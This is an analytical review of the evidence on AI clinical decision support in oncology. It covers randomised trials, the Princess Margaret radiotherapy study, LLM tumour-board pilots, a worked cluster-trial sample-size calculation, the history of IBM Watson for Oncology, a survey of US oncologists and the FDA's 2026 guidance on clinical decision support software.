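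The fall in late drug treatment is less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.70, and adjusting for clinic and period lowers it to 0.25. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had late treatment, so the adjustment is based on little data. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.37 for high-risk patients and 0.84 for the rest. The overall odds ratio would normally fall between these two, so 0.25 probably exaggerates the effect.

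It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed, because talks became more common even among patients the model had not flagged, from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. The emails comparing doctors with their colleagues probably caused that increase. The model classed 622 of the 1,417 patients who died as not high-risk, so their doctors got no text message about them.

*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a later trial with 4,450 patients, found a marginal improvement when both clinicians and patients received extra prompts. But this trial can't isolate the effect of the forecasts either, because clinicians in the control group also received messages naming the high-risk patients, according to *Proceedings of the 16th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2024).

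### Radiotherapy plans in simulation and in live use

A study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested whether doctors treat software the same way when a real patient depends on the decision. Chris McIntosh and colleagues trained a model to write prostate cancer radiotherapy plans, which set where the radiation goes and how much each area receives. Doctors compared the model's plans with conventional ones for 100 patients. They judged 89% of the model's plans acceptable and chose 72% over the human plan, according to *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a statement from UHN, the hospital's parent organisation. The whole planning process took a median of 47 hours, down from 118, according to the review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*.

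The 72% combines results from two phases. The treating physicians chose 83% of the model's plans in the simulation phase, but only 61% when the chosen plan would be used on the patient (p = 0.02), as Hospital Healthcare reports.

McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the drop in acceptance from simulated cases to live care. Doctors may look harder for faults when they are responsible for the result, or they may prefer a familiar plan. The acceptance rates don't show which group of decisions was better, but the drop makes it risky to apply results from simulated cases to a clinic. If doctors generally follow software less often in live care, experiments with simulated cases will overstate both the harm from its bad advice and the benefit from its good advice.

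Other radiotherapy studies use measures more closely related to patients' health. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a systematic review, describes a trial of software that plans the placement of radioactive seeds in the prostate. Planning was faster with the software, and the doses were no worse than with manual planning, both at implantation and 30 days later. However, dose is only an indirect measure of cure or side effects.

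*Recent Trends of Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Oncology* lists a head and neck study in which an algorithm identified suspicious lymph nodes and doctors gave no precautionary radiation to the others. Within two years, no patient had a recurrence confined to the untreated nodes. This health outcome is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the algorithm was needed, because doctors might have had the same result by picking the nodes themselves.

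### Staff and software matching patients to trials

For some patients, the best available option is a drug in a clinical trial, and hospital staff have to read long records to find out who qualifies. In a randomised trial in *Nature Communications* (2026), Parikh, Kolla and colleagues tested whether a language model helps with this reading. Trained research staff extracted the facts needed to judge eligibility from the records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with the model's help. Accuracy was 76.5% with the model and 71.1% without it, and the time per record was nearly the same (37.4 and 37.8 minutes).

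The model alone was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, but staff using the model did better than either alone. The GPT-4 trial with 92 physicians did not show the same benefit for patient care decisions. The model helped most with biomarkers, stage and response to treatment. In some other areas, automation bias limited the gain.

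The study used old records, so no patient joined a trial because of it. Parikh estimates that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week and offer at least one more patient a day a place in a trial. Parikh extrapolated these figures from accuracy, because the researchers didn't count offers or enrolments. Better extraction might also show that more patients are ineligible. Mendel.ai, which makes the software, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis. Parikh's conference disclosures for *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening* list stock in the company.

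### Language models at a working tumour board

Most studies of language models in tumour boards use past cases, but *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* is an exception. At a hospital in Mainz, Germany, researchers gave two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, the registration documents of 17 patients before the meeting. Both models ran on an ordinary laptop, so no patient data left the hospital. The board saw the models' advice only after it had discussed each patient as usual and made its decision.

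The Mainz board amended one of its 17 recommendations, adding a missing examination after Gemma flagged an unrelated CT finding that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such amendments could be anywhere from close to zero to 29%.

The board members also rated the advice for possible harm and considered it potentially hazardous in 27% of ratings for Gemma and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Several members rated each answer, so these are not percentages of patients. In some cases the models overlooked earlier radiotherapy mentioned in the documents. In another case, a model mistook tissue sampling for an operation that had left cancer behind.

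This bad advice could not easily have influenced a decision, because the ethics committee allowed the board to change its recommendation only if a model's output pointed to something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This rule protected the patients, but it also means the study can't show what would happen if a board read the advice before or during its discussion. The study also had no comparison group, and a second doctor with a checklist might have noticed the same CT finding without giving any hazardous advice.

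Larger models may do better than these two, but good results on past cases won't establish that they do. After their comparison in Aachen, Palzer and colleagues called for prospective studies of decision quality and patient outcomes before routine use.

### How a decisive trial could work

A primary care study offers a useful model of design. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to build a language model into its patient records. At key decisions, the tool shows the clinician a green, yellow or red signal. *AI in Oncology Clinical Decision Support* (Družić, 2025) reports results from 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

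These figures are weak evidence about cancer care, where the decisions and possible errors are very different. But an oncology trial could copy the main features: ordinary patients, a comparison group without the tool, and a count of errors in the care clinicians provide.

A process endpoint, which measures what clinicians do rather than how patients fare, can improve without benefiting patients. *Implementing an evidence-based computerized decision support system linked to electronic health records* (Moja, Passardi and colleagues, 2016) is the protocol for ONCO-CODES, a randomised trial planned for an Italian cancer hospital. The software generates reminders for every patient but shows them to doctors only in the intervention group, and the main outcome is the share of reminders that doctors resolve. Some reminders warn of dangerous doses, but others help the hospital document failed treatments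 in time to claim money back for expensive drugs. The hospital could therefore achieve a good result mainly through better paperwork.

A better main outcome for a treatment tool would be serious treatment errors, which the researchers would define in advance. Examples include giving a drug that the patient's biomarkers rule out, exceeding a lifetime dose limit, and starting treatment without a test that could have changed it. Oncologists from other hospitals would check the treatment patients received for these errors, without knowing which group each patient was in.

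ONCO-CODES assigns individual patients to the two groups, so the same doctor treats some patients with reminders and others without. A doctor who learns something from a reminder may apply it to patients in both groups, which would hide part of the benefit. A trial of a tumour board tool can avoid this by assigning whole boards or hospitals at random.

Suppose that boards make serious errors for 6% of patients and the tool is expected to reduce this to 4%. The researchers want an 80% chance (power) of detecting the reduction if it is real, at the usual 5% significance level. If they assigned patients individually, each group would need:

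n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power, while p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

n = 7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02²

n = 7.84 × 0.0948 / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

Assigning whole boards raises this number, because patients of the same board have the same doctors and habits in common, so each extra patient adds less new information. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, and 0.02 is a plausible assumption. With 50 patients per board, the number has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

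design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

1,860 × 1.98 ≈ 3,700 patients per group

That is 74 boards in each group, or 148 altogether. Taking more patients from each board reduces the number of boards, but it is an expensive way to do so:

| Patients per board | Design effect | Patients per group | Boards per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 2,600 | 129 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 3,700 | 74 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 9,300 | 47 |

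The trial would need at least 38 boards per group (1,860 × 0.02, rounded up) no matter how many patients each board contributes, so a few large hospitals wouldn't be enough. If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.02, a trial with 50 patients per board would need about 6,400 patients in each group. Researchers could estimate the error rate and the correlation beforehand in a silent trial, in which the treating teams don't see the software's output.

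Mistakes by the reviewers would also increase the number of patients needed. Suppose reviewers find every real error but also wrongly flag 5% of sound treatments. The observed error rates would then be 10.7% and 8.8%, and the trial would need about 3,800 patients per group before the adjustment for boards, twice as many as with perfect reviewers. This is a realistic worry, because the two oncologists in the Split study gave the board's decisions the same grade in less than a third of cases. Counting a treatment as an error only if two reviewers independently agree would reduce false alarms but miss some real errors.

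The control boards should fill in the same case form as the boards using the tool. Otherwise, a benefit could come from better-prepared cases, which a hospital could have without the software. The developers should also keep the same version of the tool throughout the trial. This is feasible with 50 patients per board, because a board that discusses ten eligible patients a week would enrol them in five weeks. Recruitment is less likely to be slow if the trial includes every eligible patient, as SHIELD-RT and the Pennsylvania trial did. Neither needed individual consent, but an ethics committee might require it for software that influences the choice of treatment.

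Survival would be a more convincing main outcome than errors, but the trial would probably have to be impractically large. Suppose that 60% of patients survive five years when their treatment departs from the guideline, and that the hazard ratio of 0.64 from the review by Ismaila and colleagues is entirely due to the treatment. About 72% would then survive five years with guideline treatment (0.60 to the power 0.64). A tool that raised adherence from 70% to 80% of patients would increase five-year survival across all patients by about 1.2 percentage points. By the same sample-size formula, detecting that difference would require about 23,000 patients per group before any adjustment for boards. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the hazard ratio reflects frailty. A trial with errors as its main outcome should still record survival, severe side effects and unplanned admissions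 in the same way at every hospital, so that researchers can later pool its results with those of other trials.

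## Systems in use in hospitals and surveys of oncologists

Hospitals have often adopted treatment software without waiting for a trial like that. The best-documented case is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreed to use by 2017. IBM built the original Watson to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and it beat the best human player in 2011. Watson's lead scientist, David Ferrucci, warned colleagues that a machine built to predict trivia answers might fail a second-grade reading test, as Lohr reported in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021). IBM's executives still chose health care as the next big project and started with cancer.

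### Training at one cancer centre

In 2012 IBM made a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK), a leading cancer centre in New York, to train Watson to recommend treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session in which three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers discussed what Watson should suggest when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors considered removing the bladder, or giving more chemotherapy with radiation, but had little evidence for either. They still had to sort treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended).

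Hospitals that bought the program entered a patient's details and got back treatments in these three groups, along with supporting articles. The recommendations came from the program's training by MSK doctors, while a separate search found the articles, so the articles did not always match the recommendations. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

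Watson learned which treatments MSK's doctors preferred, mostly from invented cases, rather than which treatments worked best for patients. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy health chief at IBM, presented to managers in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases that MSK doctors had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. IBM, however, referred on its website to "thousands of historical cases".

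MSK started with real cases in 2014, but it had a reasonable argument for using synthetic ones. Old records reflect old treatment standards, and each includes only the treatment that the patient received. However, an invented case contains only the complications its author thought of. Testing the system on real patients would have shown whether this mattered.

### Agreement with doctors in different countries

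Nearly all the published research on Watson measured concordance with doctors' decisions. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. They give the overall concordance as 81.5%, but their own table adds up to 1,522 matches among 1,807 patients, or 84.2%. Seven of the studies, with 1,738 patients, reported where the tumour board's choice appeared in Watson's answer:

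| Watson's label for the board's choice | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not available in Watson | 110 | 6.3% |

Counting only "recommended" as a match would therefore lower concordance in these studies from 84% to 55%.

Under the looser rule, a longer list is also more likely to produce a match. Suppose Watson lists four treatments as recommended or for consideration, and one of them could kill the patient. If the board chose any of the other three, the case counts as a match despite the dangerous suggestion.

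Concordance varied by cancer and stage, here again counting treatments listed for consideration:

| Cancer | Patients | Stages I to III | Stage IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Lung | 374 | 63.0% | 90.8% |
| Stomach | 107 | 68.8% | 41.9% |

The differences between stages were statistically significant for breast and colorectal cancer but not for the other two cancers. Zhou and colleagues also found lower agreement for patients with colorectal cancer who were over 70 or had a worse performance status. Doctors are more likely to want advice about these patients than about younger, fitter ones.

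Results for the same cancer also differed between countries. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites breast cancer concordance of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. In Denmark, one hospital dropped the project after finding that its doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases. Leif Jensen, who directs the centre that includes the hospital's oncology department, said Watson put too much weight on American studies.

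Some of these disagreements had little to do with medicine. In China, the main reason was cost. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. They could add local treatments to Watson, but the program's manager said the doctors saw little point in getting back recommendations they had just entered.

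Average concordance rates also hid weaker results for particular groups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% concordance for Watson across 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, but only 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

High concordance could still be useful to a busy hospital. At Manipal Hospitals in India, where Watson mostly matched the tumour board, the oncologist S.P. Somashekhar said that for every case the board discussed, there were five it couldn't. Software that reproduced the board's decisions could have offered similar advice on those five. But doctors probably bring their harder cases to the board, so the studies would also need to include cases the board doesn't discuss.

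### IBM's internal warnings

Norden reported "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" in his slides. In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label carries a warning against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

MSK said it believed this recommendation came from system testing, not from a real patient's care. Testing is supposed to find such errors, so the example alone does not prove that the released product was dangerous. Fortune (2018) wrote that no patients were harmed, but STAT reported only that the documents did not mention any harm to patients. It is unclear whether anyone had looked for it.

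The slides' criticism that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" is more damaging. Norden wrote that demanding customers would want prospective evidence that Watson improved guideline adherence, costs or quality of care. He wrote that the current system was unlikely to improve any of them, and warned that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best".

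Norden had publicly defended the lack of a trial by pointing out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because a parachute's benefit is large and obvious. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT's reporters watched Watson recommend a chemotherapy regimen that oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. One of the oncologists said that the articles gave him more confidence, but that he had not learned anything new from Watson.

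IBM answered the 2018 report by citing 11 software releases in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines. It stopped offering Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020, according to Lohr. In January 2022 it agreed to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022).

### The separate project at MD Anderson

People often confuse Watson for Oncology with the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in 2013. MD Anderson was using Watson to develop its own adviser, and IBM says that work was separate from Watson for Oncology, the Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) product.

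The Houston team wanted the software to read patients' records directly. Doctors' abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes made this harder than expected, and MD Anderson then switched to a new records system that Watson could not access. The project ended in 2016, after the centre had spent $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that an audit found MD Anderson had skirted its university system's purchasing rules. The audit was a review of procurement, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so it is poor evidence of the quality of the software's medical advice.

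### Evidence that would have exposed Watson's faults sooner

Some of the evidence was not public. If IBM had published the number of training cases and doctors for each cancer, buyers would have known that they were getting the preferences of a few specialists. Some thought the advice had a broader basis, and a surgeon at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The Danish hospital's study was also unpublished, so other hospitals could not easily learn from it.

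In a new study, independent oncologists could have marked every treatment that Watson listed as safe or dangerous for the patient, without knowing the board's choice. This would have caught a recommendation like bevacizumab for a bleeding patient even when another item on the list matched the board's decision. As of 2017, STAT had found no independent study of Watson, and all but one of the existing studies came from paying customers or had IBM staff among the authors. Later studies could also lack independence. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues' *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), which examined Watson at Bumrungrad, has IBM employees among its authors.

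Such a study would have needed enough patients. If a system makes a dangerous suggestion for 1 patient in 100, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* patients is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of patients, a study of 30 patients, the size of one of the Chinese studies, has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 patients. Researchers could find rare errors faster by writing test cases around known dangers, such as serious bleeding or a drug's lifetime dose limit, but these cases would not show how often the errors occur in practice.

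Researchers could also have rerun the same cases after a guideline changed to measure how many days Watson's answers took to change. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at MSK, said that one conference presentation had changed treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, and that updating Watson was a struggle.

None of this would have shown whether Watson helped doctors or patients, but a hospital could have rejected it without knowing that. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) suggests that, before committing to a system, a hospital ask the vendor to prove that it works on the hospital's own data, which is close to what the Danish doctors did.

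### Assistants and answer engines in 2026

The current tools differ from Watson in where their answers come from. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) worked with Google Cloud on a Guidelines Assistant that runs on Gemini. According to Družić, it answers doctors' questions using only ASCO's guidelines and links to the relevant passages. An oncologist can therefore check an answer against the guideline, whereas Watson's users couldn't look up why an MSK doctor had put a drug in the green group. Retrieval can still go wrong, and the claim that the assistant uses only vetted sources describes its design rather than a measured error rate.

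Medscape, a medical news and reference company, offers Medscape AI, a general medical answer engine that covers every specialty. In an article carried by Boston 25 News, Medscape says that cancer was the most-searched disease area in all nine countries where it analysed a sample of queries. Medscape is reporting on its own product, and the figure is weak evidence about treatment decisions because it would include a family doctor's question about a screening test as well as an oncologist's question about which drug to choose. Some queries may also be repeat attempts after an unhelpful first answer.

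Medscape plausibly attributes the interest to a rise in regular approvals of cancer medicines, from 26 in 2006–2010 to 115 in 2021–2025. A general oncologist can't easily keep up with that many drugs, and a search tool is an obvious way to try.

Doctors can also paste a case into a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT without the hospital buying or installing anything, so a hospital's list of approved software may omit much of what its doctors use. The studies of ChatGPT and Gemini described earlier are more relevant to this use than the evidence on Watson, but they tested particular versions with carefully prepared prompts.

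### Tools that prepare cases for tumour boards

Other systems organise the patient's record before anyone discusses treatment. Družić describes one at Yonsei Cancer Center in South Korea that gathers more than 800 items of data per patient into a timeline of test results, scans and earlier treatments. It can also flag care that is moving away from the guidelines. Staff rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, which suggests they find it convenient, but the rating wouldn't reflect errors nobody noticed, such as an earlier treatment missing from the timeline.

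Agents go further and propose a treatment plan. ASCO AI in Oncology's *ASCO Breakthrough* (2026) reports a conference session about a 34-year-old Vietnamese woman with rectal cancer. Pathologists first reported that her tumour could repair mismatched DNA, then corrected the result to mismatch repair deficiency, which made immunotherapy an option. Arsela Prelaj, who leads an AI laboratory at Italy's national cancer institute in Milan, described an agent her group had built from 3,000 patients' data. Its plans include recommended regimens, evidence from guidelines and reasons not to use particular drugs. The work was unpublished, so outsiders could not yet check how often the plans were right.

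The woman's case would make a good test for any of these tools. Researchers could put both the first pathology report and the corrected one in the record and see which the software follows. If it used the first, it could produce a well-organised plan for the wrong treatment.

Some oncologists already use these tools. Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, said at a lung cancer conference that AI had become useful in routine practice for reviewing patients and proposing management options. *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), which reports her talk, also notes that no AI tool is approved to determine treatment for a patient with lung cancer.

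Aldea thought a much narrower tool was among the closest to approval. It measures a protein called TROP2 on digital tumour slides to identify patients likely to benefit from the drug datopotamab deruxtecan. In a phase III trial, patients who tested positive did better on this drug than on docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy. But nobody had yet published a prospective validation of the test. Such a specific tool is easier to test than a general-purpose chatbot, though it is useful to far fewer patients.

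### How 204 US oncologists would handle AI advice

Andrew Hantel, of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, and his colleagues surveyed 204 oncologists from 37 US states about the ethics of AI in cancer care. The survey ran from 15 November 2022 to 31 July 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The Hospitalist describes the sample size and response rate as moderate and the participants as apparently representative of the country. Of the oncologists surveyed, 45% were familiar with clinical decision models and 47% had received some education about AI in health care.

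The researchers asked what the oncologists would do if an AI model recommended a different regimen from their own:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Present both and let the patient decide | 36.8% |
| Present both and recommend the oncologist's | about 34% |
| Present both and recommend the AI's | about 22% |
| Present only the oncologist's | 5% |
| Present only the AI's | about 2.5% |

Letting the patient decide was the most common response, chosen by 36.8% of the 204 participants, but it led the next most common by only about six people. The margin of error on that share is about 7 percentage points either way. News reports emphasised this ranking, but the finding that roughly 93% would tell the patient about both options is firmer.

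Whether that is good practice depends on the kind of disagreement. If the software suggested three months of chemotherapy for the piano teacher and her oncologist preferred six, she should hear about both, because the choice depends partly on how much she values the feeling in her fingers. But the Munich patients who should have had chemotherapy before surgery would gain nothing from hearing that a model had mistakenly suggested palliative care. The oncologist would have to recognise the mistake and either leave the suggestion out or explain why it was wrong. The survey question did not distinguish between these kinds of disagreement.

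About 85% of the oncologists thought that oncologists should be able to explain a model before using it in the clinic, but only 23% thought that patients should be able to explain it too. Hantel saw a tension between expecting so little of patients and letting them decide, and took it as a sign that many doctors are unsure how to act. Oncologists at academic centres were about 2.5 times as likely as others to leave the choice to the patient.

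Of the oncologists surveyed, 81% thought that patients should consent to the use of an AI model in treatment decisions. How this applies to current tools is less clear. Few doctors ask permission to consult a guideline, and a search assistant that quotes the guideline is not very different. An agent that reads the whole record and proposes a regimen is closer to what the survey described. The survey asked only doctors, and patients might have different views on which uses require consent.

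About three quarters (76.5%) of the oncologists surveyed agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% were confident that they could identify a biased model. Even they may be overconfident, since a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell whether a model treats groups differently. Most (91%) held developers responsible for legal problems caused by AI, while 47% held oncologists responsible and 43% held hospitals responsible.

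The survey opened two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its answers are a poor guide to what oncologists do or think in 2026. Surveys of actual use would help, and Družić and the Association of Oncologists in Bosnia and Herzegovina have surveyed oncologists there about how they use AI tools, including for clinical decisions. Such a survey has to separate doctors who ask a chatbot to edit a letter from those who ask it to choose a drug if it is to be informative about treatment.

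### Why adoption and trust are poor evidence of safety

Watson's record shows that enthusiasm for a system can far exceed its usefulness. In June 2017 the head of IBM Watson Health told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the product away. Norden's slides from that summer quoted a doctor at the Florida hospital who said the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. The next year IBM said that 230 hospitals were using its products. STAT gave this as the number using Watson for Oncology, but the statement Fortune quoted also covered IBM's genomics products. Either way, the number of customers doesn't show whether patients got better treatment.

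Doctors' experience is not a much better safety check, because they may see too few serious errors to notice a pattern. If 1 suggestion in 100 were dangerous and oncologists caught nine out of ten of these, a hospital that used the software for 200 patients a year would give a dangerous treatment about once every five years. Its doctors could honestly report that the system had never caused a problem, especially if the one bad outcome looked like an ordinary complication.

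A hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no oncologists was following Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of the programme at Bumrungrad, whose company was the hospital's majority owner. With no oncologist to catch errors, the hospital would give about two dangerous treatments a year at the same error rate and number of patients. Its patients might still have been better off than with generalists working alone, who also make mistakes. To find out, someone would have had to compare the treatments patients received before and after Watson arrived.

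## Regulation and legal responsibility

In the United States, regulators often have not checked the software that advises doctors on cancer treatment. Whether a tool needs checking depends mainly on what information it takes in and how it presents its advice, and much less on how badly a mistake could hurt a patient. European law covers more of these tools, but its AI-specific duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

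### The four US criteria

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The regulator's reading of the law is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
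2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a guideline or a published trial.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a medical device. A tool could therefore be exempt from device regulation when only oncologists use it, but lose the exemption if its maker also offers it to patients.

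The first criterion excludes software that analyses genetic sequences as well as software that analyses scans, because the FDA counts sequences as patterns. Software that reads the file of variants from a gene sequencer and suggests drugs is therefore a device. If a doctor instead types in the result of an authorised test for EGFR mutations, software can list the matching lung cancer drugs and remain exempt. The molecular tumour board tools that Frederickx and colleagues studied start from lists of variants, so many of them would probably be devices in the US.

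### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one answer instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Under the new version, a "specific" treatment output or directive still fails the third criterion for non-device software. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

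The FDA is being lenient here, but the software is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy without a new law. The guidance also gives examples instead of a test for when only one option is appropriate. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose between several suitable antibiotics, so the example seems broader than the rule. FDA Law Blog calls the change significant but "a bit confusing".

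The FDA lists software as fully exempt if it tells a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for which a particular chemotherapy drug is approved. That is different from recommending the drug, but a busy doctor may treat the two the same way.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA has changed its guidance. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's recent activity as a significant shift. That activity included withdrawing, on 7 January, guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, although the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental.

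The FDA changed its treatment of automation bias between its 2022 and 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software. In 2022 it discussed the bias under the third criterion and warned that it may occur when software gives a single answer, according to *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, a page by the consultancy NAMSA. The 2026 guidance discusses it under the fourth criterion instead and no longer links it to single answers. The FDA now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), confirms that urgency no longer counts under the third criterion but still matters under the fourth.

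The only research the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision support, published by an aeronautics institute. Urgency probably makes the bias worse, but the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors in written cases with no emergency. Choosing a cancer drug is usually not urgent either, so having time to decide is weak protection against automation bias.

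### Four invented tools

Suppose a US hospital is considering four products. The first is a guideline lookup tool in which the doctor enters the cancer type, stage and biomarkers and gets a list of permitted treatments. The second is a chatbot sold for oncology that reads a clinic letter and names one regimen. The third predicts from pathology slides whether a tumour will respond to a drug. The fourth recommends a daily radiation dose, much as ARCliDS does.

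| Tool | 1: No images or signals | 2: Medical information | 3: Recommendation, not directive | 4: Reviewable basis | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline lookup | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if it shows its sources | Exempt |
| Chatbot | Passes if it reads only text | Uncertain | Fails if several regimens are suitable | Uncertain | Probably a device |
| Slide model | Fails | Fails | Depends on its output | Uncertain | Device |
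| Dose adviser | Fails if it analyses scans | Fails if it analyses scans | Probably fails | Uncertain | Almost certainly a device |

The guideline lookup is the easy case, but the FDA still recommends that the software identify the guideline and its date or version, explain how the patient's details match the criteria, and flag missing information. For the piano teacher, the software should list CAPOX and FOLFOX and flag her mismatch repair result if it is missing.

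The slide model does not meet the first criterion, and the FDA's leniency does not apply because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. A review before sale would cover only the claims the maker asks the FDA to assess, as the ArteraAI authorisation for prognosis shows. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. A company may therefore be able to avoid FDA review by having hospitals send slides to its own laboratory and selling the result as a laboratory service.

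The dose adviser closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of a device, software that uses a patient's scans to create a radiotherapy plan. Its maker could try to avoid the first criterion by asking doctors to type in tumour measurements from a radiologist's report. That might work for a single measurement, but a series of blood markers taken during treatment is harder to classify, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern in some examples and as ordinary medical information in others. The adviser would still name one dose, even though the ARCliDS experiment, in which doctors chose very different doses for the same patients, suggests that more than one is usually appropriate.

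The chatbot's regulatory status is the least certain. It fails the third criterion when it recommends treatment for the piano teacher, who has several reasonable options, but the FDA's leniency might apply when a patient has only one. The guidance does not explain how to classify a product used for both kinds of patient. The chatbot's maker could avoid the question by having it list three regimens in order of preference. The FDA accepts prioritised lists, so the chatbot would then pass the third criterion without any change to the underlying model.

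It could still fail the second criterion. Faruq and Deoras say that software fails it by basing a recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. A model trained on undisclosed internet text seems to fit that description. Retrieval from a named guideline would help, but the model's training would still influence the answer.

Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for. If the company does not offer it for treatment decisions, it does not become a device when a doctor pastes in a case. The easiest tool for doctors to use may therefore be one that no device regulator has examined.

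### Whether a doctor can review a language model's basis

The FDA doesn't mention language models in any of its examples, so the meaning of "independently review" has to be inferred from comparable cases. In two of the examples, software ranks approved treatments using clinical study results and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer software is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, the studies closest to the patient's case and the drugs' warnings, while the depression software leaves these out and is therefore a device.

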